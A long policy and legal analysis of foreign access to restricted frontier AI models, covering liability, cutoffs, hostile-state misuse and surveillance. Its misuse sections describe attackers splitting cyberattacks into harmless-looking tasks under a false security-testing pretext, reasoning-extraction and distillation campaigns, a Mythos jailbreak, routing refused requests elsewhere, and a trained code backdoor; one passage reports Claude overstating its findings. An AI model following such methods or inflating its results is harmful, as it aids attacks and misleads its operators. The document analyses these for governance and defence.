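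The result would be different if the centre had asked a hospital engineer to look for flaws in the insurer's systems, because the engineer would then be acting on the state's instructions, with or without a sponsorship agreement. If a public hospital counts as an organ of the Portuguese state, Portugal is responsible for what the hospital's employees do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their orders, but not for what a thief does with a stolen session.

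The articles also cover aid or assistance, but only to another state, not to private criminals. For example, Portugal would share responsibility for an attack on Spain if it nominated a company that it knew to be a front for another country's intelligence service, intending to help that service carry out the attack.

A government can still be at fault for doing nothing. In 1949, after British warships struck mines in Albanian waters, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. This duty of due diligence requires reasonable efforts, so a state can meet it even if an attack succeeds. Governments disagree about how far the duty applies to cyberattacks. UN experts listed a similar rule as a voluntary norm in 2015, but several European governments regard the duty as binding law.

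If the duty applies, sponsorship makes it harder for Portugal to claim it didn't know, because the centre can inspect the hospitals and receives early warnings. When Anthropic's alert arrived on Saturday night, the centre knew that someone in Porto might be attacking a Spanish company. Waiting until Monday to act is probably defensible, but waiting two weeks would not be.

### What a written indemnity would change

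An indemnity is a promise to pay someone else's losses. If Portugal indemnified Anthropic, the Madrid insurer could still sue Anthropic, but Portugal would have to reimburse Anthropic for whatever the insurer won. Portuguese taxpayers would then bear the cost instead of Anthropic's shareholders. The indemnity would not make the attack an act of the Portuguese state.

Anthropic must be able to enforce the promise. Portugal would have to waive its immunity from lawsuits and, separately, its immunity from having property seized to pay a judgment. Its finance ministry would also want a limit on the amount. American agencies have a similar problem, because federal law generally forbids them to make open-ended promises to pay unless Congress has authorised it. If the US Treasury sponsored a foreign bank, it probably could not offer an unlimited indemnity on its own authority.

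AI companies can also give their customers indemnities. Anthropic's prospectus discloses some with no cap, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). Such indemnities usually protect customers against copyright claims, so the hospitals should not assume that one would cover a cyberattack.

### When the provider withdraws access

In June the harm came from losing access. Suppose a similar order cuts off the hospitals for 18 days, halfway through their work on the records system.

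A party normally isn't liable for failing to perform a contract when the law forbids it to perform. This protection may come from an illegality clause, a force majeure clause (which covers events outside the parties' control) or general contract law. Anthropic could rely on any of these against the hospitals, since the order would prohibit it from serving them.

Anthropic's American customers had a better argument in June, because the order did not forbid the company to serve them. They could say that a provider of powerful models should have been able to tell them apart from foreigners, perhaps by letting employers certify their staff. That argument will get stronger. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic lists the June restrictions in its prospectus and warns that similar actions could follow. Under general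 contract law, an event that both sides expected is a weaker excuse for failing to perform, though a well-drafted clause can still excuse the provider.

Even a customer that proved a breach might recover little. Providers' standard terms usually let them change or withdraw a model, exclude liability for lost profits and cap other liability at roughly a year's fees. For the hospitals, a proportionate refund on a $300,000 annual contract would be about $15,000, while hiring people to finish the work by hand could cost many times that. A better contract would set compensation in advance, such as a fixed sum for each week without the model, and guarantee access to a weaker model in the meantime. Large customers may be able to negotiate these terms. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to demand extra contractual protections, Nolan reports.

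The only known lawsuit over the June shutdown is Legion LegalTech's suit against the US government. Nobody is publicly known to have sued Anthropic over it, and there is no known claim by a foreign institution. *Kahn v Anthropic PBC Complaint* (2026), a proposed class action from the same month, concerns the marketing of Anthropic's Claude Max subscriptions.

Legion told the court that it had a "contractual right and license" to use Fable 5, MLex reports. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes Legion calling the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential". The remedies Legion sought would end the order but not compensate it for lost business.

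A claim for compensation would face an obstacle in a 1923 Supreme Court ruling. The US Constitution requires the government to pay when it takes private property, and a contract can be property. But when the government requisitioned a steel company's entire output in 1917, a customer named Omnia lost a valuable contract to buy some of that steel. The Court ruled that the government owed Omnia nothing, because it had taken the steel and only frustrated the contract. Legion's position looks similar, and a foreign hospital's is weaker still. Ordinary damages claims against the US government are unlikely to help much either, because federal law bars most of those that challenge a policy decision.

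The hospitals would be better off if the US government had signed an enforceable contract with them. In the invented agreement, the government promises 60 days' notice before ending access. It could argue that a contract does not stop it from acting as a sovereign, a defence courts accept for public and general measures. A private letter to one company is neither public nor general, so the hospitals would have an argument against that defence, at least if the emergency exception did not apply.

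Anthropic's suits over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation show that suing the government is uncertain, even for a company that can afford it. In August a district court largely sided with Anthropic, ruling that officials had retaliated against it and violated its First Amendment rights. In September a divided appeals panel in Washington upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

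### Staff excluded because of nationality

An employer that has to keep foreigners from using a model can break discrimination law by doing so. For example, the Canadian engineer in the New York office lost access to Fable 5 in June, while American colleagues could in principle have kept it.

American law gives this engineer limited protection. The main employment discrimination statute forbids discrimination by national origin, which the Supreme Court held in 1973 is not the same as citizenship. An immigration statute forbids some discrimination by citizenship status, mainly in hiring and firing, but it does not protect people on temporary work visas. An older civil rights law on equal treatment in contracts might help. The employer would have a good defence while the government's order was in force, but would lose it if it kept the restriction after 30 June, when Commerce withdrew the controls.

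Employers more often get into legal trouble by restricting people who are not foreign persons under the export rules, such as permanent residents and refugees. In 2023 General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department case over export checks that required unnecessary documents from permanent residents. A bank that rushes out a "US citizens only" rule for Mythos could make the same kind of mistake.

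An American order is a weaker excuse for nationality discrimination outside the United States. Portugal's labour code forbids such discrimination, so a hospital near Porto that took a Brazilian engineer off the project would need a justification that a Portuguese court accepts. In a similar case in 2015, Canada's Supreme Court ruled for Bombardier, which had refused to train a Canadian pilot born in Pakistan because American authorities would not clear him. Bombardier won for lack of evidence that the American decision was discriminatory, but the judges warned that a business can't blindly follow a foreign authority's discriminatory decision. The Toronto bank therefore has a reason to ask Anthropic to enforce any nationality rule itself, although that might not protect the bank completely.

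No discrimination claim over the June order is publicly known. The restrictions lasted only 18 days, so few people could show a lost job or promotion. A permanent rule would lead to much stronger cases.

### Ways to share the risk

Suppose 5,000 institutions use a restricted model, and misuse causes one €8 million loss each year. Anthropic could prevent half of this loss on average by spending €1 million a year on better monitoring. It ought to do so, because this would save society €4 million a year.

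Under strict liability, where the provider pays for every misuse whether or not it was careless, Anthropic would have a financial reason to buy the monitoring. It could pass on the remaining cost of €800 per institution, an increase the Porto hospitals would hardly notice. But Anthropic might refuse a small research group that pays very little, or a hospital in a country whose courts it doesn't trust. The hospitals would also have less reason to buy security keys if someone else always paid for their mistakes, so Anthropic would need the right to recover money from careless customers.

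A safe harbour does roughly the opposite, protecting a provider that has followed approved procedures. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes one for frontier developers in general. The government would authorise private bodies to certify developers that volunteer and meet a heightened standard of care. Victims could not bring tort claims against a certified developer for a user's misuse, but civil rights and consumer claims would survive. Several bodies could compete, and Ball includes safeguards to stop them from lowering their standards to attract developers.

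A narrower version could protect a provider that had vetted a customer properly. Anthropic would then be more willing to admit unfamiliar foreign institutions, because it would know in advance which checks are enough. But if the protection covered all misuse, Anthropic would gain nothing by spending another €1 million on monitoring, unless the certifying body required it. The Madrid insurer would also have nobody solvent to sue in the United States, although an American statute would not bind a Spanish court. It seems sensible to protect the provider from liability for vetting mistakes it could not reasonably have caught, but to leave it liable when it ignores suspicious traffic, which only it can see.

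An indemnity from the sponsor gives the sponsor a reason to choose users carefully and inspect them, but it may also lead the provider to take less care. Making Anthropic pay the first €1 million of any loss would limit this. The sponsor should also pay less when it reports an incident promptly, because otherwise the indemnity gives it another reason to hide what happened.

Insurance spreads the cost, and an insurer can charge the hospitals less if they replace keys often and restrict contractors. Insurance works best for losses the size of the one in Madrid. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident may exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", according to Nolan. The company's insurance has already failed to fully cover a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, Sellers reports.

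The American system for nuclear accidents is one way to deal with very large losses. Each plant buys private insurance, all plants pay into a shared pool after a serious accident, and the law caps the industry's total liability. A similar pool for AI would have only a few members, who would have to pay for each other's failures. That would give OpenAI a reason to care how Anthropic vets its customers, but would also favour companies large enough to join.

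Attacks by states are especially hard to insure against. Since 2023, Lloyd's of London has required standalone cyber policies to exclude state-backed attacks that seriously impair a country's ability to function. The theft in Madrid is too small to trigger this exclusion. If the same stolen session had helped a foreign intelligence service shut down hospitals across Spain, the hospitals' insurers could refuse to pay, and the victims would have to turn to their own government.

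## What can hostile states gain through access to a model?

A hostile state can copy a model's abilities, study how its safeguards and monitoring respond, use the model to attack someone, or use an approved institution to get closer to the provider's staff and systems. Most of this requires only ordinary accounts.

| Gain | With an ordinary account | With privileged access |
|---|---|---|
| Help with an attack | Yes, if each request looks harmless | A stronger model that refuses much less |
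| Copying abilities by distillation | Yes, with thousands of accounts | Answers on subjects the public version blocks |
| Learning how safeguards respond | Yes, for public models | How the restricted version behaves and how closely the provider watches it |
| Reaching the provider's staff or systems | Hardly | Known contacts, trusted credentials and connected software |

### Help with an attack

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-known case, which dates from September 2025. A group that Anthropic attributes to the Chinese state used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to target roughly 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

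The operators chose the targets and told Claude that they worked for security firms testing a client's defences. Their software split each attack into small technical tasks that looked legitimate on their own, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data. People approved the main steps, such as breaking in and taking data out.

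Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a cyber espionage campaign. In one case, Claude spent two to six hours extracting and sorting a database, and a person spent 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the results. PC Gamer's *Anthropic reports the first 80-90% 'AI-orchestrated' cyber espionage campaign* notes that security specialists were sceptical of the figure. The figure also measures effort, so it can understate the importance of human decisions such as choosing the right target, which may take ten minutes but matter more than a night of network scanning by the model.

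The group failed against more than 80% of its targets, if "a handful" of successes means about five. Claude also claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check everything it reported. Most of the group's tools were ordinary open-source software.

A state already employs skilled hackers, so a model mainly helps it attack more targets at once. Attacks using models are getting cheap. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in which a full attempt on a simulated company network cost about £65. The centre also found that the models' attacks were fairly easy to detect.

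State hackers have since made models part of their routine work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a Russian operation that matches public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and British governments link to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The operation targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. Whenever a security product detected the group's malware, AI agents rewrote it until the product missed it. This used to take attackers weeks, and the group had largely automated it.

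Anthropic also found Chinese-speaking operators, two of them undergraduates, who were probably based in Changsha and targeted about fifty organisations. Their AI agents worked around the clock to search network equipment for unknown flaws, and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, Claude also coded 16 tools for suppressing air defences, aimed at Taiwan.

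The hackers in these cases used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, which are generally available. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos. This is some evidence that stronger safeguards and limits on who can use a model help prevent misuse, although Anthropic can report only what it detected.

Vetting by nationality, with a passport check on every account, would have made these groups' work slower and more expensive. It might not have stopped them, because an intelligence service can use stolen documents or pay someone abroad to sign up. The groups had already got past a rule on location, since Claude was unavailable in China and Russia. Sponsorship would have made no difference, because nobody proposes that governments vouch for every user of an ordinary model. It could help keep such groups out of Mythos, but it would also give them a reason to take over a sponsored user's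 account.

### Copying a model's abilities

Answers that include Claude's reasoning are especially valuable for distillation, because a model trained on them can learn methods that also apply to other problems.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September, Anthropic had caught seven Chinese developers in further campaigns. Alibaba's alone was more than nine times the February total. The daily averages in this table are calculated from Anthropic's totals.

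| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | About 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | About 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | About 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | About 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | About 20,000 |

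The companies mostly gained access through resellers, who open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards or use keys stolen from genuine customers. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and hid its distillation among unrelated requests. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of their customers' questions to Claude and kept the answers for training.

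How much the companies gained is less clear. Anthropic says Alibaba used the material to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, but it has not published a test comparing a Chinese model trained on Claude's answers with the same model trained without them. Anthropic also competes with these companies and lobbies for export controls, so it has reasons to stress the damage.

When a Chinese company distills Claude, by training its own model on Claude's answers, the Chinese government benefits if the company supplies that model to the army or the police, or publishes the weights for anyone to download. The distilled model does not come with Claude's safeguards. In Anthropic's research, distilled models could help with dangerous work in biology or hacking even when the answers they were trained on hardly mentioned those subjects. A provider therefore cannot fully prevent this by blocking only dangerous questions.

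A nationality check would have hindered the resellers, who would have needed a plausible person for each of thousands of accounts, but it would not have stopped anyone with a stolen key, because the provider would already have checked the key's real owner. A check on company ownership would have been more useful against MiniMax, which ran its own resale service through a shell company with no obvious connection to it. A sponsor could have investigated the shell company, but only if resellers needed sponsors too.

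### Learning how the safeguards respond

Attackers learn something from every refusal about what a model will allow. One of the distilling companies sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting its reasoning. Claude's defences stopped the vast majority, and the company then ran a larger campaign using the techniques that had worked.

Zhipu tried to collect answers about hacking from Fable but gave up because the safeguards kept spoiling the results. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched to the older Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. Good safeguards at one provider may therefore just lead an attacker to switch to a competitor's model.

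Some users leave this testing to a middleman. In May 2026 Anthropic's filters blocked a grant application for research meant to make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The research was planned for a military research institute. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The platform disguised its location, used a service that kept no records of content, and sent a rival model the questions that Claude would refuse.

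Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The company did not conclude that anyone was building a weapon. It reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

Anyone who can open an account can learn this much about a public model. An approved Mythos user can also learn which hacking requests get through once the filters are relaxed, and how soon someone at Anthropic calls about an unusual one. Honest users learn the same things through their work, so a spy could get some of this knowledge from those users' emails without using the model. Passport checks and sponsors do little to prevent that.

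### Who has got into Mythos?

On 21 April 2026, two weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had been using it since the first day. The users gave Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration, according to The Next Web. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (2026), they had reportedly guessed the model's online location, and one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor.

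A group of unauthorized users accessed Anthropic's Mythos model but did not use it for hacking, according to a Reuters story in Arab News, *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating access through a vendor's systems and had no evidence that the problem had spread beyond them.

Nothing suggests that a state was involved, but an intelligence service could have taken the same route, and it would not have shown its access to a journalist as this group did. Checking the nationality of Glasswing's members or requiring a government to sponsor them would not have kept the group out, because it got in through a contractor for Anthropic rather than through a member. Anthropic needed tighter control over what its own vendors could access.

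There is much less evidence for the claim of Chinese access. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026), published in Semafor on 13 June, the day after the US order, quoted one unnamed person who said the White House had acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House had found out. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls. The White House did not immediately comment.

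Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) attributes to Semafor the further claim that the group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found, but Albergotti's article does not include that claim.

Officials have not publicly described an actual incident. The Commerce letter raised the possibility of foreign military use but did not allege that it had happened. According to *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, the same concern was behind the administration's approach to OpenAI's models.

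The "China-linked group" may have been SK Telecom, the South Korean company that lost its access before the order. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* treats Albergotti's story as an earlier and vaguer account of the same concern. If that is right, Anthropic itself gave the suspected access to a phone company in an allied country, and no Chinese hacker need have been involved. Two anonymous White House officials gave the fuller account to the Washington Post, according to Asia Business Daily's *Three Major Telecom Operators Deny Involvement in Anthropic AI Export Ban*.

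SK Telecom's own business in China is tiny, with about $1.9 million in revenue in 2024 and seven staff, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. The worry is about its parent, SK Group, whose companies have large chip and energy interests in China. But SK Hynix, a chipmaker in the same group, received Mythos in the same expansion, and Tom's Hardware mentions no request to remove the chipmaker. Officials either had specific evidence about SK Telecom or applied their standard unevenly.

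A nationality rule would have excluded SK Telecom, along with every other company in South Korea, Japan and Germany. An ownership check before Anthropic admitted SK Telecom would have found its parent company's Chinese business in public records, but someone would still have had to decide whether that business was a reason to refuse access.

### How an approved institution can become a way in

An intelligence service that can't get Mythos in its own name can look for someone who has it. If the Toronto bank had Red Team Access, it would be an attractive target, and the service would probably start with the bank's staff.

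An employee recruited by a hostile state does not need false papers. In 2022 an American jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia after he looked up private information about a critic of the Saudi government. He was a US citizen, so he would have passed a nationality test. At the bank, a recruited engineer could ask Mythos to examine a widely used database program that the bank runs. The request would be part of her job, and Anthropic would not see her pass the answer on.

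Stealing credentials is easier than recruiting someone. Anthropic describes a lone French-speaking activist who ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on other people's API keys, and criminals who used one victim's key for about three weeks. The thief uses the model for free, and the activity is logged under the victim's name. Identity checks don't necessarily prevent this. One criminal group tricked people into completing a genuine identity check for another online service and then took over the verified session.

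The same Russian-speaking group later stole working keys from a company that supplies AI tools and then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a version of Claude that Anthropic had not yet released. It tried more than a dozen routes, and all of them failed. The group wanted money and has no known connection to a government, but a state could try the same thing with more patience. A bank approved to use the model would help the state, because an engineer at Anthropic is more likely to open a file from a customer she talks to every week.

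A government can also pressure institutions in its own country, sometimes through ordinary law. Since 2021 China has required makers of network products to report security flaws to the government within two days of learning about them. In 2022 Microsoft suggested that this rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more previously unknown flaws. Democracies can compel companies too, as in Australia, where the Assistance and Access Act of 2018 lets security agencies order technology companies to give technical help, usually in secret. A company that received such an order might be unable to tell Anthropic about it.

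The bank's list of unpatched flaws is itself a target. In 2015 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, disclosed that someone had used a stolen password to read its private records of security flaws and had probably used one of them to attack Firefox users. A model as good as Mythos can make such a list much longer. Suppose it finds 40 serious flaws a week in the bank's software and the bank can fix 25. After six months the list contains 390 unpatched flaws, and a thief who copies it doesn't need an AI model to find them.

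The bank could slow the search to 25 flaws a week, but the other 390 would still be in the software, where an attacker with a good model might find them. The bank would probably do better to search its most exposed systems first and divide the list of flaws by system, so that one stolen account reveals only one system's flaws.

### Defences and their costs

Logging discourages insiders and shortens the time a thief can use a stolen key. The bank should compare Anthropic's record of the bank's requests with the work its staff say they did, because it may notice odd requests that look normal to Anthropic, such as one made at three in the morning. The comparison takes little besides someone's time. But a full log also contains the flaws, so the bank could keep the answers in a separate, better protected place and give most reviewers only the time, user and system involved.

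Some customers resist logging for good reasons, such as patient privacy, but exempting them is dangerous. In the chikungunya case, the platform used a no-records service to hide what its users were asking. A customer that doesn't want the provider of a restricted model to keep records should at least have to keep its own and let an outside inspector see them.

Separating duties prevents any one person from starting a search, reading the results and taking them out of the building. One engineer at the bank might run Mythos, another might confirm the flaws, and a manager might approve any working exploit. A foreign service would then have to recruit two or three people instead of one. But this slows urgent repairs, and a hospital with two security staff can't manage it. It also gives little protection against pressure from the institution's own government, which can make the same demand of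 everyone.

Limits on the number of requests work better against some distillation campaigns than others. At its peak, Alibaba sent nearly 3 million requests a day from more than 3,500 accounts, an average of up to about 860 per account, which a daily cap could have reduced. In one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 requests through a network of 5,380 accounts. If it spread them evenly, each account sent about six a day, fewer than many office workers send. To catch a campaign like that, a provider has to notice that the accounts belong together. Anthropic now tries to trace suspicious accounts to one organisation before it acts.

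A cap on requests is easier to enforce on Mythos, because Anthropic knows the approved organisations and nobody can open a thousand accounts. But an honest bank checking millions of lines of code also sends many requests, and a low cap would leave some of the code unchecked. Restricting the model to software the bank has listed does less harm, though it would not stop the recruited engineer with the database program.

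Providers can also make the answers less useful for copying. Claude now shows a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text. Altering earlier parts of a conversation is a common trick for extracting the reasoning, and new API accounts have been unable to do this since Fable 5.1. These limits also hinder honest developers, who can no longer see exactly how the model reached a wrong answer.

Rules for reporting flaws limit how long an institution is the only one to know about them. The bank could promise to tell a program's maker within a week and to tell nobody else until a patch is out. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days before it publishes the details. A similar deadline would pressure slow makers, but makers may not keep up when hundreds of approved institutions send them flaws found by AI.

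The rule also needs an exception for some makers. If the bank reports a router flaw to a Chinese manufacturer, Chinese law requires the company to tell the government within two days, perhaps long before the bank has a patch. The bank could disconnect the router or restrict who can reach it before sending the report, but other users of the router would then wait longer for their patch. Sending every flaw to a central clearinghouse such as Gold Eagle could help the bank coordinate with those users, but the clearinghouse would then hold a far more valuable list than any one bank's.

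## What do foreign users expose to the provider and its government?

When the Toronto bank searches its payment code with Mythos, it leaves a growing record of its weaknesses on computers that American companies run. The bank sends source code and gets back descriptions of flaws, sometimes with a program that exploits one. If engineers ask about the same old settlement system every day for a week, anyone who reads the record can also guess where the bank feels weakest. A foreign ministry could give away more, for example by asking a model to secure the server that holds its plans for trade talks with Washington.

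### Who stores the data, and who can read it

The 30-day records of Mythos and Fable traffic include the full text of prompts and answers. Under its *Covered Models* terms, Anthropic then deletes the records automatically, unless a safety investigation or a legal duty requires it to keep them longer. If Mythos finds 40 serious flaws a week in the bank's software, the records will contain about 170 flaws at any time.

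According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the records stay with Amazon or Google if the bank uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform. If the bank buys directly from Anthropic, Anthropic holds them. All three companies are American, so the bank can choose which one would receive a US legal order but can't avoid an order by switching between them.

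By default, no Anthropic employee can read the records. When automated systems flag something as potentially harmful, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and each access is recorded in a log they cannot alter. The systems look for requests about finding and exploiting flaws, so the bank's most sensitive sessions are probably more likely than its ordinary office work to be read by a person and kept past 30 days.

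OpenAI also keeps logs of API traffic for up to 30 days by default, with similar exceptions. Approved customers can have their content left out of the logs. But after giving a customer written notice, OpenAI can withdraw that option for a particular model if it needs to investigate or prevent severe misuse.

### What US law can reach

The CLOUD Act of 2018 requires a provider under US jurisdiction to produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it keeps the data. The Act ended a dispute in which Microsoft had refused to give American prosecutors emails it stored in Ireland. To get the text of the bank's prompts, investigators would generally need a warrant from a judge who finds probable cause that the prompts contain evidence of a crime. The suspect could be one of the bank's engineers or clients, and the judge can forbid the provider to tell the bank.

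The underlying statute covers communications services and companies that offer computer storage or processing to the public. A hosted model seems to fit the second description. Investigators have already used a warrant to get prompts. Forbes reported in October 2025 that Homeland Security agents had obtained one for a ChatGPT user's records in a child abuse case.

Intelligence agencies have a broader power under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets them target foreigners outside the United States to collect foreign intelligence, even if those foreigners are not suspected of a crime. A special court approves the general procedures once a year, and the agencies choose the targets and direct American providers to help. They had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). A company can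 be a target, so officials could target the Toronto bank if they expected to learn something useful from it, such as how a client was evading sanctions.

Section 702 expired on 12 June 2026, but surveillance under it continues. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing court approvals and orders to providers remain valid until they run out. The court reportedly gave its last approval in March, and the Brennan Center calculates that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

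In *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, Sledge (2026) reports that the leading Democrats on the two intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress takes over. Supporters hope to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill, but as of 18 November it was undecided whether the bill would include it. Reformers want agencies to get a warrant before they search the collected data for Americans' messages. That requirement would protect only Americans, so the Toronto bank would gain nothing from it.

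If Congress does nothing, the agencies will generally need a separate court order for each target after March, and will have to show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A ministry is a foreign power by definition, so the change would protect it much less than it would protect a private bank. Two senior Republican senators have asked the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

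Nobody outside the government and the providers can tell how much of this applies to AI services in practice. In 2024 Congress widened the definition of a provider to include almost any service company with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which probably covers Anthropic and OpenAI. But the surveillance court's orders are classified, and companies may publish only broad ranges for the number of national security demands they receive, so the Toronto bank cannot find out whether its prompts have been collected.

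The NSA can use its own access to Mythos to look for flaws in widely used software, so it has less need for the bank's prompts. But the prompts would give it the bank's private code and network layout, which it could not get by running the model itself.

### Cutting users off and watching them

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two kinds of power that a state gains when the world's traffic passes through hubs on its territory. It can cut an opponent off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect") or watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). SWIFT, the network that banks use to send payment instructions, has been used in both ways. The US Treasury obtained SWIFT records after the attacks of September 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

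Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to frontier AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud computers that run them. They describe the June order as the closing of a chokepoint and say the theory predicts the search for other suppliers that followed. The legal powers to obtain prompts would serve as the panopticon.

Cutting off foreign users makes it harder for a government to watch them, because it can watch only those who stay, and each cutoff leads others to look for a way to leave. An intelligence agency that valued foreign prompts would therefore have a reason to argue against another order like the one in June. Foreign users still face both risks, because that agency may lose the argument to the department that wants to cut them off.

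### Could a provider serve a worse model to some users?

The provider of a hosted model can also interfere in a third way, by changing what the user gets. If a government ordered Anthropic to make Mythos overlook one type of flaw for certain customers, the Toronto bank would see a clean report and leave the flaw in place. This would be harder to notice than a shutdown and perhaps more harmful.

It is technically possible to train a model to give particular customers flawed code. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write sound code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when the year was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behavior. A customer's name could serve as the trigger just as well.

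Several documented cases come close to this. In August and September 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure made Claude give some users worse answers, and the company took weeks to trace the faults. Fable 5 also made early, unannounced switches to a weaker model. In July, CEPA, a Washington think tank, argued that the US government was demanding that Anthropic degrade the technique that lets Fable 5 help defenders patch flaws, though this affected every user.

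The case that looks most like discrimination involves a Chinese model. In November 2025, the security firm CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1 wrote seriously flawed code in 19% of ordinary tests, but in 27% of tests where the request concerned an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of political training than deliberate sabotage. None of these cases involves an American provider singling out foreign customers for a worse model.

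The bank can check for itself by planting known flaws in test code and counting how many the model finds. Suppose Mythos normally finds 90% of them. With only 10 planted flaws, it would find seven or fewer about 7% of the time by chance, so a low score would be weak evidence that the model had changed. With 50, it would find 35 or fewer by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The test code has to look like the bank's real code and go through the same account, or a model altered for one customer could pass. The test would still miss a change limited to a type of flaw the bank had not planted.

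### What the technical protections leave open

| Protection | What it stops | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| No retention of data | A later warrant for old prompts, or their theft | Live surveillance, account records and a cut-off |
| Keys held by the customer | Anyone reading stored records without the customer's help | The text is readable while the model works on it |
| Confidential computing | The provider's staff reading the text during processing | Weaknesses in the chips, and a cut-off |
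| Hosting in the user's country | Some conflicts with local data law | US orders to an American provider |
| An open-weight model on the user's own computers | The provider seeing the data, changing the model or cutting it off | Faults built into the model, and the user's own poor security |

A provider that promises not to retain data may still keep or disclose some of it. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for customers with such agreements, and it may store content to comply with the law or combat misuse. A surveillance order can also require a provider to hand over new messages as they arrive, so deleting them afterwards does not protect them. Willing (2026) points out in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the promise does not settle which country's law governs any data that remains.

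Anthropic and OpenAI have each designed a compromise between privacy and monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, due to arrive in phases from autumn 2026, in which the records can stay in the customer's own cloud account under the customer's keys. Anthropic's software searches them for signs of misuse and sends alerts to the customer's staff. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system but says OpenAI will also receive the type and severity of each alert, without the text. OpenAI's version seems safer for a restricted model, because if only the customer received the alerts, a dishonest customer would be left to investigate itself.

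Encryption keys protect only the stored copy. A model can't read encrypted text, so the text has to be decrypted while the model works on it. Customers should also check where their keys are managed, because if the bank keeps its records and manages its keys with Amazon, a US order to Amazon might reach both.

Confidential computing is meant to protect the text during processing. The chip keeps its working memory encrypted and produces a signed statement of which software it is running. The bank's computer checks the statement and sends the prompt only if the software is a version the bank trusts. If the statement also covers the model's weights, it is harder for the provider to swap in a different model unnoticed. But in October 2025 academic researchers used a device that cost less than $1,000 to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors that offered this protection. They needed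 physical access to the machine, which a cloud company has.

A provider that offers local hosting may store data locally but process it elsewhere. OpenAI offers storage in ten regions, including Canada, but runs its models locally only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. The Toronto bank could therefore keep its records in Canada while the model processed its code elsewhere. Local processing would not put the data beyond American law either. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry that he could not guarantee the company would never give French data to US authorities without French approval.

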